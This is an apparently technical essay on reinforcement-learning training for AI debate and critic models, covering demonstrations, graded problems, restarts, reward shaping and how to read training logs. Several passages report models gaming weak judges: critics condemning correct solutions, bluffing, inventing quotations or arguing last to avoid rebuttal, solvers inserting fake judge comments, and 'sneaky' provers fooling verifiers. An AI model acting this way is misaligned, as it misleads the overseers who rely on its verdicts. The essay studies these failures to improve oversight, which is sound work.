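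Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with true labels. It was slow to learn to convince the judge, but when they rewarded it only for saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do that reasonably well. Since a critic like this can already tell that something is wrong, its demonstrations should concentrate on making the flaw obvious to a weaker judge. Demonstrations won't help much, though, if the judge is too stubborn or inconsistent.

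### Retrain the model on its own wins

In expert iteration, the model supplies its own demonstrations:

1. Sample several attempts at each question from the current model.
2. Keep the winning attempts.
3. Train the model to imitate them, and repeat with the improved model.

Expert iteration avoids the cost of human writers, and its examples are already in the model's own style. But it depends on the model's probability of winning, as reinforcement learning does. With 1,000 questions and eight attempts at each, a model that makes correct moves 80% of the time would produce about one honest forty-move win. At 90% it would produce about 118, so an initial set of human demonstrations may make expert iteration possible by raising the model's accuracy.

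The developer can also use inserted errors to get the first wins. The developer tells the critic that the flaw is in step 27, lets it write and defend the objection, and keeps the attempts that are honest and win. The critic then trains on these attempts with the hint removed. If the critic gets each of the other three moves right 80% of the time, about half of the hinted attempts succeed, compared with 1% without the hint.

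The developer also has to decide what counts as a win. If only the judge's verdict counts, each round multiplies the odds of honest play by the ratio of the honest win rate to the dishonest one. In the two-strategy example, that cuts the share of honest play from 5% to 2.6% in the first round. Checking against known answers or known flaws filters out more false arguments. But a debater can reach a correct answer dishonestly, so someone should read a sample of what remains. Easy questions will supply most of the wins, and limiting how many wins to keep from each question prevents the easy ones from dominating the next round.

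### Limits of imitation

People can't demonstrate arguments they can't construct, and oversight games are meant for questions people can't answer unaided. One answer is that demonstrations only have to get training started. Another is that inserting a flaw takes less skill than finding one. The critics trained by McAleese and colleagues caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool as the contractors who supplied the data. Neither answer helps with obfuscated arguments, because nobody can write the refutation.

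Imitation may also teach the model to sound like an honest critic without looking for flaws. Suppose each demonstration is a claim like "step 27 divides by zero when $a = b$", and the flaw is equally likely to be at any of forty steps. A model that can't find the flaw minimises its imitation loss by naming each step equally often. It will then be wrong 97.5% of the time while sounding as confident as a critic that has checked. Training on hinted attempts has the same risk. To reduce this risk, demonstrations should show which steps the critic examined, what it tested at each, and why it moved on.

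*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests a way to detect this failure. In it, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on code and logic problems, without training either. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Compared with a consultant arguing alone, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

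Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can apply the same comparison to a newly trained critic. The developer shows the critic solutions to held-out problems, some with inserted flaws, and records whether it agrees with each solution and whether it names the real flaw. If imitation has made the critic win more debates but no better at judging solutions or naming flaws, the critic has probably learned only the style.

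Demonstrations can also narrow what the model tries later, because making one kind of argument more likely makes others less likely. If all the examples attack algebraic steps, a critic may stop checking whether a theorem's conditions hold. Suppose it caught an unmet condition in 1% of attempts before the demonstrations and 0.01% after. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success then drops from 7.7% to 0.08%.

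Some evidence suggests that this trade-off can be favourable. With worked solutions, Cai and colleagues' models gained several times as many solvable problems as they lost. A developer would have to measure the trade-off separately for debate. Varied demonstrations and fewer passes over them should limit the losses. To check, the developer can leave one type of flaw out of the demonstrations and compare pass@256 on that flaw before and after imitation. If pass@256 falls sharply, the demonstrations are too narrow or the model has trained on them for too long.

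## Shorten the search with easier problems, restarts and earlier rewards

Demonstrations change the model before the search begins. A developer can also change the task so that a model that would almost never win the full game can still earn some reward. The developer can start with easy questions, start rollouts partway through the game, or give rewards before the final verdict.

### Graded problems

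Suppose the critic practises on short proofs first, and the developer doubles the number of moves each time the critic halves its error rate per move:

| Moves needed | Chance of each correct move | Chance of an honest win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 40 | 0.975 | 36% |

At every stage, over 95% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one honest win, compared with about 0.1% for a critic that starts with forty moves and has a 0.8 chance of getting each one right. The schedule depends on skill learned on short proofs carrying over to longer ones. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the general aim as focusing the search on what the model can learn at its current level.

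Formal theorem proving is the best-documented case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. The reward is therefore very reliable, but it is nearly always zero on hard problems because a proof with one gap gets the same score as a meaningless one.

AlphaProof, which pairs a language model with the algorithm behind a champion Go program, dealt with this by collecting an enormous number of problems of widely varying difficulty. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a second model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the stock of formal problems at 80 million. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, so a mistranslation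 that made a statement false could still be useful practice. Training on each verified proof helped the model solve harder problems.

For a target problem that was still too hard, AlphaProof trained during the contest itself:

1. Generate many variants of the target.
2. Search for proofs of the target and its variants.
3. Train on whatever the kernel accepts, and repeat until a full proof of the target appears.

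AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days. It didn't solve the two combinatorics problems, so training on variants of a target problem doesn't always lead to a solution. The model has to be able to solve at least some of the variants, and solving them has to teach it something it can use on the target.

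Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, split hard theorems into smaller ones:

1. A large general-purpose model plans a proof in ordinary language and writes the plan as a chain of Lean statements, with a placeholder where each proof should go.
2. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each statement, using the earlier ones as assumptions.
3. If it proves them all, the pieces form a complete proof of the original theorem.
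4. The statements also become training problems, both with and without the earlier ones as assumptions.

Splitting a proof into lemmas greatly reduces the number of attempts needed because the checker certifies each lemma separately. If a forty-step proof breaks into eight lemmas of five steps each, a prover that gets 80% of steps right proves each lemma in about three attempts. It needs about 24 short attempts in total, compared with 7,500 long ones to prove the theorem whole. Someone still has to find a plan whose lemmas are true and easier to prove than the theorem.

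Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of proofs this way for problems that the small prover couldn't solve in one go, and used them as demonstrations for the final model. They then ran reinforcement learning only on problems that this model could sometimes solve, with 32 attempts at each. The final model solved 88.9% of a test set of mostly school-level competition problems with 8,192 attempts at each. On PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition, it solved only 49 of 658.

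*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, excluded any training problem that the starting model proved more than three times in a set number of attempts, and any that it could not prove under any prompt. The researchers kept problems that the model could prove only after reading a summary of its own failures. During training, the success rate on these problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

Such a filter saves computation, but it also removes the problems on which exploration has failed. In debate, it would discard the questions on which the model never wins honestly, which would make the training curve look better. A developer who filters should keep the discarded questions and test them again as the model improves.

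Theorem provers have improved quickly since then. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench using about 500 days of one Google AI chip's time per problem, while ByteDance's system solved 88% with much less. Logical Intelligence claims that its *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in a later version of the benchmark by August 2026, averaging about 18 lemmas and $74 per proof.

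Training on graded problems doesn't fully explain these results. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system that solved all twelve problems of the 2025 competition using existing models, with no further training. The models plan a proof, check the plan, write the Lean code, and revise the plan when a part fails. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A search with a reliable checker can therefore find very long valid arguments, though the Riemann proof gives little evidence about which training method helped.

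In debate, an easier question also has to exercise the skill the hard question requires. If the flaws in short proofs are all arithmetic slips, the critic will learn to recheck arithmetic and may still overlook the division by $a-b$.

Longer proofs are also harder for the judge to check. It can check a five-step proof itself, so a vague complaint about rigour fails. On a forty-step proof, that complaint wins a third of the time, and the graded critic's honest line wins only slightly more often, at 36%. The developer should therefore wait until the critic plays better before lengthening the proofs. If it plays each move correctly 99% of the time, a forty-move honest line wins 67% of the time.

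### Restarts partway through an honest line

A restart keeps the question at full length but begins the rollout near the end. With a complete honest line of forty moves, it works like this:

1. Copy the first 39 moves into the transcript and let the model play only the last. It succeeds 80% of the time.
2. Train until it makes that move reliably, then start one move earlier.
3. Continue back to the beginning, where the untrained model's success rate was 0.013%.

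Suppose 100 wins at each stage raise the new move's success rate from 0.8 to 0.98. The model's first attempts at the whole line then succeed about 36% of the time. All forty stages take about 7,600 rollouts in total, roughly as many as ordinary sampling takes on average to get a single win.

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this idea to language models. The goal was to get the benefits of step-by-step supervision while rewarding only the final answer. This can work because, if a model nearly always wins from one position but loses when it starts one move earlier, the extra move probably caused the loss.

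*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) used restarts to train agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Training began near the end of successful examples and gradually moved to positions the agent had reached itself. The method rewarded openings more when more of the continuations from the positions they reached succeeded, and rewarded continuations for finishing the task. It beat strong baselines at both model sizes tested. But it needs successful examples and a way to reset the task, and it provides no training signal when every continuation fails. Progress can also stall if the agent's own openings never reach a position from which it can finish the task.

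Resetting a debate, which the turn-by-turn algorithm of Foster and colleagues also requires, is easy, since a developer only has to copy the transcript. Each restarted debate still costs a verdict, though. The harder requirement is the honest line itself. A developer who doesn't have a complete one can take mid-game positions from several places:

- **The model's own attempts.** *ExTra* (2026) takes partial solutions from a model's attempts at hard problems and restarts from the one where the model was least uncertain. It trains only on the newly written part. In a debate, this rule could backfire, because the critic may be most certain when it begins its usual complaint about rigour.
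- **Other models.** *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) used openings written by smaller models. Some were misleading and average reward fell, but fewer groups had identical rewards. The larger model eventually learned to recover from imperfect openings on most problems.
- **Failed arguments that need repair.** *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) turned recent failed proofs into tasks in which the model had to find the gaps and fix them.
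- **Planted flaws.** A developer who put the flaw in step 27 can write a transcript in which the critic has already named that step and the defender has replied that the algebra is right. The critic then practises explaining the case $a = b$, even if nobody has written the rest of the debate.

Planted flaws would help the critic that names step 27 in 2% of rollouts but then argues badly. If it gets each of the three remaining moves right 80% of the time, it wins 51% of the debates in which it names the step. If practice from restarted positions raises that success rate to 98% per move, it wins 94% of them. Its overall rate of honest wins rises only from 1% to 1.9%, because restarts do not make it better at finding the step. But training now almost always rewards it when it names step 27 in an ordinary debate.

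As with demonstrations, some restart positions should contain a mistake, such as a wrong accusation that the critic has to withdraw. The transcript also includes the opponent's earlier moves, so a position copied from a debate with a weak defender may never come up against a strong one. The developer should regularly replace old positions with ones from debates against the current opponent.

### Rewards before the final verdict

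A judge can also score individual steps or rounds. When the critic names step 27 and then wrongly attacks the algebra, the judge could reward the accusation and penalise only the bad explanation.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the part of a failed attempt that comes before its first error. In a simplified setting, a branching tree with few correct paths, this takes exponentially fewer samples than rewarding only the final result, because failed attempts also provide information. In the forty-move example, where each move has an 80% chance of being correct, a rollout makes about four correct moves before its first mistake, so almost every failure provides information about several moves.

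*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) tested step-level rewards on real proofs. Lean can locate the first failing command in a proof. The method gave full reward to every command in a valid proof. In a failed proof, it gave one score to the commands before the first error and another to the rest.

The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, training raised one model's success rate on a competition test set from 56.7% to 59.2%, but its rate on a set of undergraduate problems barely changed, going from 19.1% to 19.0%. Step-level rewards also beat final rewards alone in most settings. One difficulty is that a valid command may bring the proof no closer to completion, just as a debater can make a true remark that is irrelevant to the dispute.

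Rewarding each remark the judge accepts can change which strategy is best. Suppose a win is worth 1 and each accepted remark is worth 0.05. A critic that wins with four accepted remarks scores 1.20, while one that makes 25 true but pointless remarks and loses scores 1.25.

### Early rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of early reward that avoids this problem, called potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a score for how promising each position $s$ is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

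$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. In a debate of fixed length $\gamma$ can be 1. The extra rewards over a whole debate then add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the developer sets the potential of every final position to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

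Let $\Phi$ be the judge's current confidence that the critic is right, starting at 0.3 and defined as 0 at the end of the debate. In a winning debate, $\Phi$ might go to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 0, and these changes give extra rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.9. In a losing debate, it might go to 0.4, 0.15 and then 0, giving 0.1, −0.25 and −0.15. Both sets of rewards add up to −0.3. Padding a debate with pointless remarks doesn't increase this total, because any confidence gained is subtracted by the end.

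The same cancellation holds in a game. If the potential is fixed, each debater's total reward changes by an amount set before the first move, so neither has more or less incentive to change policy, and the equilibria stay the same. The game also stays zero-sum if whatever is added to one debater's reward is subtracted from the other's. But this doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, or which one it would reach.

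In its basic form, GRPO uses only each rollout's total reward. Because of the cancellation, shaping adds the same −0.3 to every debate on the same question, so it has no effect. Shaping helps only if training credits each move with the rewards that follow it, either all of them or only the next few. With a shorter window, good moves earn credit faster, but the learner depends more on the potential being accurate. Kim and Yun interpret their rewards as a rough approximation of shaping, with the potential equal to the chance that someone could complete the proof so far.

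A misled judge can then send the search the wrong way even though the best policy hasn't changed. Suppose a vague complaint about rigour raises the judge's confidence from 0.3 to 0.5, while naming step 27 lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2 because the step looks fine until the critic explains the case $a = b$. A learner that credits each move with its immediate effect gives the complaint +0.2 and the honest accusation −0.1, so the earlier reward makes the plausible false line easier to find.

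The developer can measure a position's potential by playing many continuations from it and counting the wins, instead of asking the judge for its opinion. In the example, the critic wins 51% of continuations after naming step 27, compared with a third after the vague complaint. Naming the step therefore gets more credit, even in a debate that the critic goes on to lose. It takes about sixty continuations from each position to tell these rates apart at two standard errors. However, the win rates depend on the critic's current skill. If the critic made each of the remaining three moves only half the time, it would win 12.5% of continuations, and naming step 27 would look worse than the vague complaint. The critic should therefore practice those moves from restarts before the developer uses this method.

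A model judge can also score a plan before anyone has carried it out. *Seed-Prover 1.5* needed this because Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas would imply a theorem without checking whether the lemmas are true. A prover working in ordinary language tried to refute each lemma, and a single false lemma gave the whole plan a score of −1. So did having fewer than three lemmas or too low a score from the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an opponent for a similar purpose in prover-estimator debate, which rewards the players each round.

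*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* first rewarded correct final answers, then used a model to score whole proofs, since a correct answer can hide gaps in the reasoning. The researchers describe the second reward as closer to what they want but "more vulnerable to judge artifacts". They also stored rare successful proofs and trained on them again. A developer could do the same with an honest win that comes up once in several thousand debates, before the model learns to make the vague complaint instead.

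### Bonuses for novelty

When none of the model's attempts win, a developer can reward it for trying something different. The developer can use a novelty bonus, like that of Tuyls and colleagues, or an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more responses.

How much variety helps depends on why the honest move is rare. A critic that spread its accusations evenly over the forty steps would name step 27 in 2.5% of rollouts, barely more than the current 2%. If it instead concentrated on other steps and named step 27 only once in 10,000 rollouts, spreading its accusations evenly would make the honest move 250 times as common. If all eight critics in a group had to accuse different steps, one of them would name step 27 in 20% of groups, compared with 15% if each independently had a 2% chance of naming it.

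But thirty-nine of the forty accusations are false, and a novelty bonus rewards all forty equally. The danger is greatest when all eight rollouts lose, because the bonus is then the only difference between their rewards. GRPO divides by the spread of those rewards, so even a tiny bonus pushes the policy towards novelty about as hard as a real win would push it towards winning. The developer can avoid this by leaving the bonus out of that division. On questions with known answers, the developer can also restrict the bonus to honest wins, which helps the policy keep several honest strategies but doesn't help it find the first one.

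### From proof checkers to human or model judges

Graded problems and restarts help by shortening the search, so they don't require a formal proof. Training a model to argue honestly about drug trials, for example, can begin with a small trial or restart from the middle of a debate.

The freedom to retry doesn't carry over from Lean to a fallible judge. Lean rejects a false lemma however many times a prover submits it. If a judge accepts a particular false subclaim in 5% of attempts, and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of accepting that subclaim at least once in sixty attempts. Splitting an argument into lemmas makes this worse. In the example of eight lemmas, suppose the judge accepts every sound attempt and 5% of unsound ones, and the prover retries each lemma until the judge accepts it. Only 46% of the finished arguments would be sound throughout. Lowering the judge's error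 rate to 0.5% would raise this to 92%.

Lean also guarantees that the lemmas together imply the theorem. In an ordinary debate, the judge must decide whether the subclaims are enough to establish the conclusion, and may get that wrong.

Even a perfect checker only confirms the statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that researchers found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match the paper's argument, though the Lean proof probably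 did solve the problem.

A debater can exploit the same gap by winning on a narrower claim than the one in dispute. The defender of the forty-step proof could prove the theorem for $a \neq b$ and let the judge assume it holds in general. An early reward for winning that sub-debate would reinforce this evasion.

A developer can therefore test the judge before splitting debates into smaller ones or rewarding single rounds. The test uses subclaims with known answers, including some that are true but don't support the conclusion. How often the judge wrongly accepts a subclaim shows how many lemmas an argument can have before most accepted arguments contain a bad one. With a false acceptance rate of 5% and the prover in this example, the limit is seven.

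## Read a training run for signs that honest play is missing

A developer can choose a good base model, add demonstrations, shorten the search, and still end up with a critic that never points out a real flaw. The usual training curves may not show this, because the other player can keep improving.

### A run in which solutions improved and criticism got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained language models on debates about competition mathematics, in work that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own. The same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played both sides. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and another model judged whether the solution was valid. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard benchmark. The researchers compared four set-ups:

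1. The proposer works alone and the judge's verdict is its reward. They expected this to be the floor.
2. A two-turn debate has a proposal and a critique.
3. A four-turn debate adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic.
4. The proposer works alone and earns reward for matching the true answer. They expected this to be the ceiling.

Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates per question, the same batch size as in the earlier examples. Those 512 debates gave 1,024 rollouts, one for each player in each debate. Each piece of writing was limited to 768 tokens. The researchers estimated the cost of the four-turn format at about $2.50 a step, or $250 for 100 steps. At that price, running four set-ups three times each would cost about $3,000.

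The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every set-up. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both debate formats finished between the floor and the ceiling. With a stronger judge, the same Qwen model that played the debaters, the set-ups did about equally well. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so debate could add little.

Meanwhile, in the four-turn run with the weak judge, agreement between verdicts and true answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling a complete solution incomplete. In the four-turn format, it would first agree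 with the proposal and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving while the judge rejected its correct work, which is possible if the judge rejected wrong work even more often. For example, if a judge accepts 30% of correct proposals and only 10% of wrong ones, training still favours the correct ones.

The researchers are cautious about these results. They ran each set-up with a single random seed, worked harder on the debate prompts than the floor prompts, and did not test which parts of the debate set-up mattered. The debaters' prompts also encouraged truth-seeking, which may account for some of the good behaviour. Kenton and colleagues add the model had nearly mastered these questions before training, and think this is why the researchers held it back with a short limit on its reasoning.

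The accuracy comparison is therefore only suggestive. The evidence for the spurious critiques is stronger, because they appeared with both judges and a critic also came to dominate the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues.

### When the critic has no honest way to win

If a proposal is correct, an honest critic can only report that it found no error, and under these rules it then loses. Any reward the critic earns on correct proposals comes from misleading the judge or from the judge's own mistakes. Spurious critiques of correct proposals are therefore a failure of incentives, and a longer search would not fix them because there is no honest winning strategy to find.

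Wells and colleagues blame two rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the proposal, and the critic speaks last. They suggest either penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a complaint is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that the judge does better when the solver speaks last. Kenton and colleagues tried a three-turn format that gave the solver a final rebuttal, using a judge that they had weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. Without the rebuttal, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. With it, the critic behaved much the same, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts held up better. The extra turn did not make either player more honest, since the solver's rebuttals were also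 full of capital letters and accusations.

If the proposal is wrong, an honest critic can win by showing where the error is. A critic that makes a generic complaint instead may have failed to explore. But a weak judge may accept the generic complaint as often as the real objection, in which case the real objection earns no more reward in training.

The two situations also affect each other. As the proposer improves, the critic sees fewer wrong proposals. With 512 debates per step, about 205 have a wrong proposal when the proposer is 60% accurate, and only 51 when it is 90% accurate. The critic then practices mostly in debates it can win only dishonestly, and it may start arguing dishonestly even when the proposal is wrong. Adding proposals with planted flaws to every batch would counteract this.

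A rejected correct proposal can also mean that the *proposer* failed to explore. Some rebuttal might have convinced the judge that the complaint was unfounded, but the proposer may never have tried it. Each role therefore needs a separate test for failed exploration.

### Insert the honest line and score it

By definition, a better strategy that training missed would get more reward than the current policy in the same game, so a developer can test a candidate strategy by playing it and comparing the rewards.

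1. Choose questions with known answers on which the role has something true to say that ought to win. For the critic, these are wrong proposals in which someone has located the error.
2. Write the honest line, or get it from a stronger model or from the same model with a hint about the flaw.
3. Play it against the current opponent in place of the policy's own moves. The opponent replies freely, so whoever supplies the honest line has to answer those replies too.
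4. Score the debate with the same judge, prompts, length limits and number of votes as in training.
5. Score the policy's own play on the same questions.

If the inserted line wins clearly more often than the policy's own play, training has not found it or has not finished reinforcing it. If it wins about equally often, the policy gains nothing by switching to it, and the developer has to change the reward. If it wins less often, the problem is the judge, the rules or the quality of the inserted play.

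Suppose a developer runs the test on 200 forty-step proofs, each with one planted flaw. These numbers are invented:

| Who plays the critic | Critic's win rate |
|---|---|
| The trained critic, throughout | 33% |
| A person names the flawed step, then the trained critic continues | 51% |
| A person, throughout | 85% |

With 200 proofs, a difference of ten points or more is unlikely to be chance, so training has clearly missed the honest strategy. The middle row helps to show that naming the right step would add 18 points with the critic's present skill, and arguing the point well afterwards would add another 34. Demonstrations of how to find the step would help the critic name it, and restarts from positions where the critic has already named it would help it learn to argue the point.

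If the person had won only 20% of the debates, the developer would change one thing at a time to find out why. If a stronger judge sides with the person on the same transcripts, the problem was the original judge. If the person starts winning once the critic has the last word, the problem was the rules. If a rewritten critique wins by working through a case such as $a = b = 1$, the first version was badly argued. If none of these changes helps, the supposed honest strategy may not be a winning one.

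Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) gives an example of how much the quality of a critique can matter. The researchers collected many critiques of a program that gave wrong answers to a problem about random walks. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a critique that found no failing input, and a zero chance after another that offered one.

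The program does fail on that input, returning 6 when the correct answer is 5. (A random walker who starts in the middle of three points in a row needs one step to reach an end and, on average, four more to reach the other.) But the critic said the correct answer was 4, so the judge reached the right verdict partly because of a false calculation. Anyone who borrows a line from a model for this test should therefore check every claim in it before calling it honest.

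The current opponent has probably not encountered the inserted line, and might learn to answer it. A win in this test shows that the policy is missing reward now, but further training is needed to show whether the advantage lasts.

### What to log

The insertion test takes too much work to run at every step, so the logs should show where it is worth running.

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
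|---|---|---|---|
| Honest win rate, by role and question length | Near zero for one role or for long questions | The search does not reach the honest line | Few chances to win honestly, a stronger opponent, a judge that copes badly with length |
| Share of groups without signal | High and not falling | Wins are too rare to learn from | Questions so easy that one side always wins |
| Variety of arguments | Falls early | The policy has settled on one attack | That attack is right for most of the questions |
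| Judge accuracy, on right and wrong proposals separately | Falls for one kind | A player has found a false argument that works | The remaining errors are subtler |
| Distance from the ceiling | Stops shrinking | Training is missing good play | A noisy judge, or too little training |
| Distance from the base model | Stays near zero | The policy has hardly searched | A strong KL penalty or a low learning rate |

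The critic's honest win rate should cover only wrong proposals. Otherwise it will fall as the proposer improves, even if the critic finds errors as well as before.

Generic attacks can also spread because of how training groups the debates it compares. Wells and colleagues compared critics across eight separate debates on the same question, so each critic faced a different proposal. A critic that faced a wrong proposal would probably score above average whatever it said, and training would reinforce what it said. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by fixing the debate up to a randomly chosen turn and sampling several alternatives for that turn only, so all the critics in a group attacked the same solution. A developer who sees generic attacks spreading should check for this flaw before attributing them to a failure of search.

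A developer can measure variety by sorting a sample of arguments by type and tracking each type's share. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it began to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also helps to record the length of the judge's written evaluations, which shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run.

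Overall judge accuracy can look healthy when the judge is barely discriminating. Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It equals

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{v\,(1-v)}}$$

where $J$ is, as before, the rate at which the judge accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of solutions that are correct is $c$, and the share that the judge accepts is $v$. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 76 of those and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its MCC is only 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

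High reward on held-out questions is also weak evidence of honest play. When Kenton and colleagues trained on true answers, reward was much higher on training questions than on held-out ones. The gap was much smaller when a model was the judge. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A trick that works on the judge may therefore carry over to new questions better than honest skill does.

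The win rate in self-play can stay flat while both players improve. Arnesen and colleagues instead measured debaters by their win rate against other training checkpoints, and Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint with slightly earlier and later opponents. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%, and the two showed no clear cycling. These results show when the players stopped getting better at winning, but not whether they won honestly.

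Kenton and colleagues measure how close debate gets to the ceiling by dividing debate's gain over the set-up without a critic by the ceiling's gain over that same set-up. By this measure, their debate training recovered about 45% of the gap. But the ceiling also comes from a reinforcement learning run, which may itself have missed good strategies, and it covers only the solver. The nearest equivalent for a critic is to train one on true labels and measure how well it tells right solutions from wrong ones.

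### A policy that hardly moves

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often broke a claim into subclaims that were barely related to it. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives do not translate into strategies that reinforcement learning can find.

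Guan and Hou's logs support a narrower conclusion. The prover's KL divergence from the base model stayed almost flat, so its poor play came mostly from the base model. In the main experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times. Larger models did no better, though even the eight-billion-parameter version ran for only 120 iterations, which took four days. A language model judged the final subclaims, and Guan and Hou report that its rewards correlated only weakly with correctness.

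The game also differed from the zero-sum one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match true labels for each subclaim. The run is therefore little evidence of what behaviour the protocol's incentives would produce. Guan and Hou sensibly propose making the rewards reliable first, then training the estimator until it is well calibrated, and only then training both players together.

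### Does the critic need training at all?

If training teaches a critic to find more real errors, a solver should learn more from that critic than from a fixed one. Arcadia Alignment found little sign of this on 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions. The researchers imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and picking those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but picking stronger critiques added almost no accuracy on average.

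The results varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques did help, because the better critics could find an input that made the program fail. On another question, even the best of ten critiques contained no such input, and picking stronger critiques made the result worse. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques usually helped more than picking the most damaging one.

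Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view and consider it essential to train both players together. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. One possible explanation is that a solver trained for many steps learns to get past a critic that never changes, while picking the best of a few samples puts too little pressure on the critic to expose this weakness. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that it applied too little pressure, but neither group has tested the explanation directly.

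If a trained critic adds nothing, the likely cause is either that the fixed critic already finds most of the errors that matter or that training failed to teach the new one to find more. A developer can start by comparing the critic's own verdicts with the unaided judge's, as Elasky and colleagues did. Running the insertion test on errors that both critics miss would then show whether the trained critic could have earned more reward.

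### How quickly a liar finds a way through

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues measured the other side of the search, namely how long a dishonest player takes to find a false argument that works. Their prover and verifier came from the GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school mathematics. In the main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Training went in rounds:

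1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using an equal number of each from provers in earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover with reinforcement learning in both its helpful and its sneaky role.
3. Reset both models to their original weights, add the new solutions to the verifier's data and start again.

In the early rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to reach that level. The researchers also trained separate attackers to exploit each verifier. From the second round on, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attacker for 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth stayed vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

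The same measurement would work for debate. A developer can periodically train a fresh copy of the base model, rewarding it only for winning with false arguments on questions with known answers, and count the training steps until it succeeds. If the count falls as the main run continues, the game is becoming easier to win dishonestly.

Two problems in these experiments could easily be mistaken for failures of exploration. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. With a different reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed stopped rising from round to round. The researchers suspected that the two roles had drifted into different styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. High accuracy therefore may not mean that a judge is checking the work.

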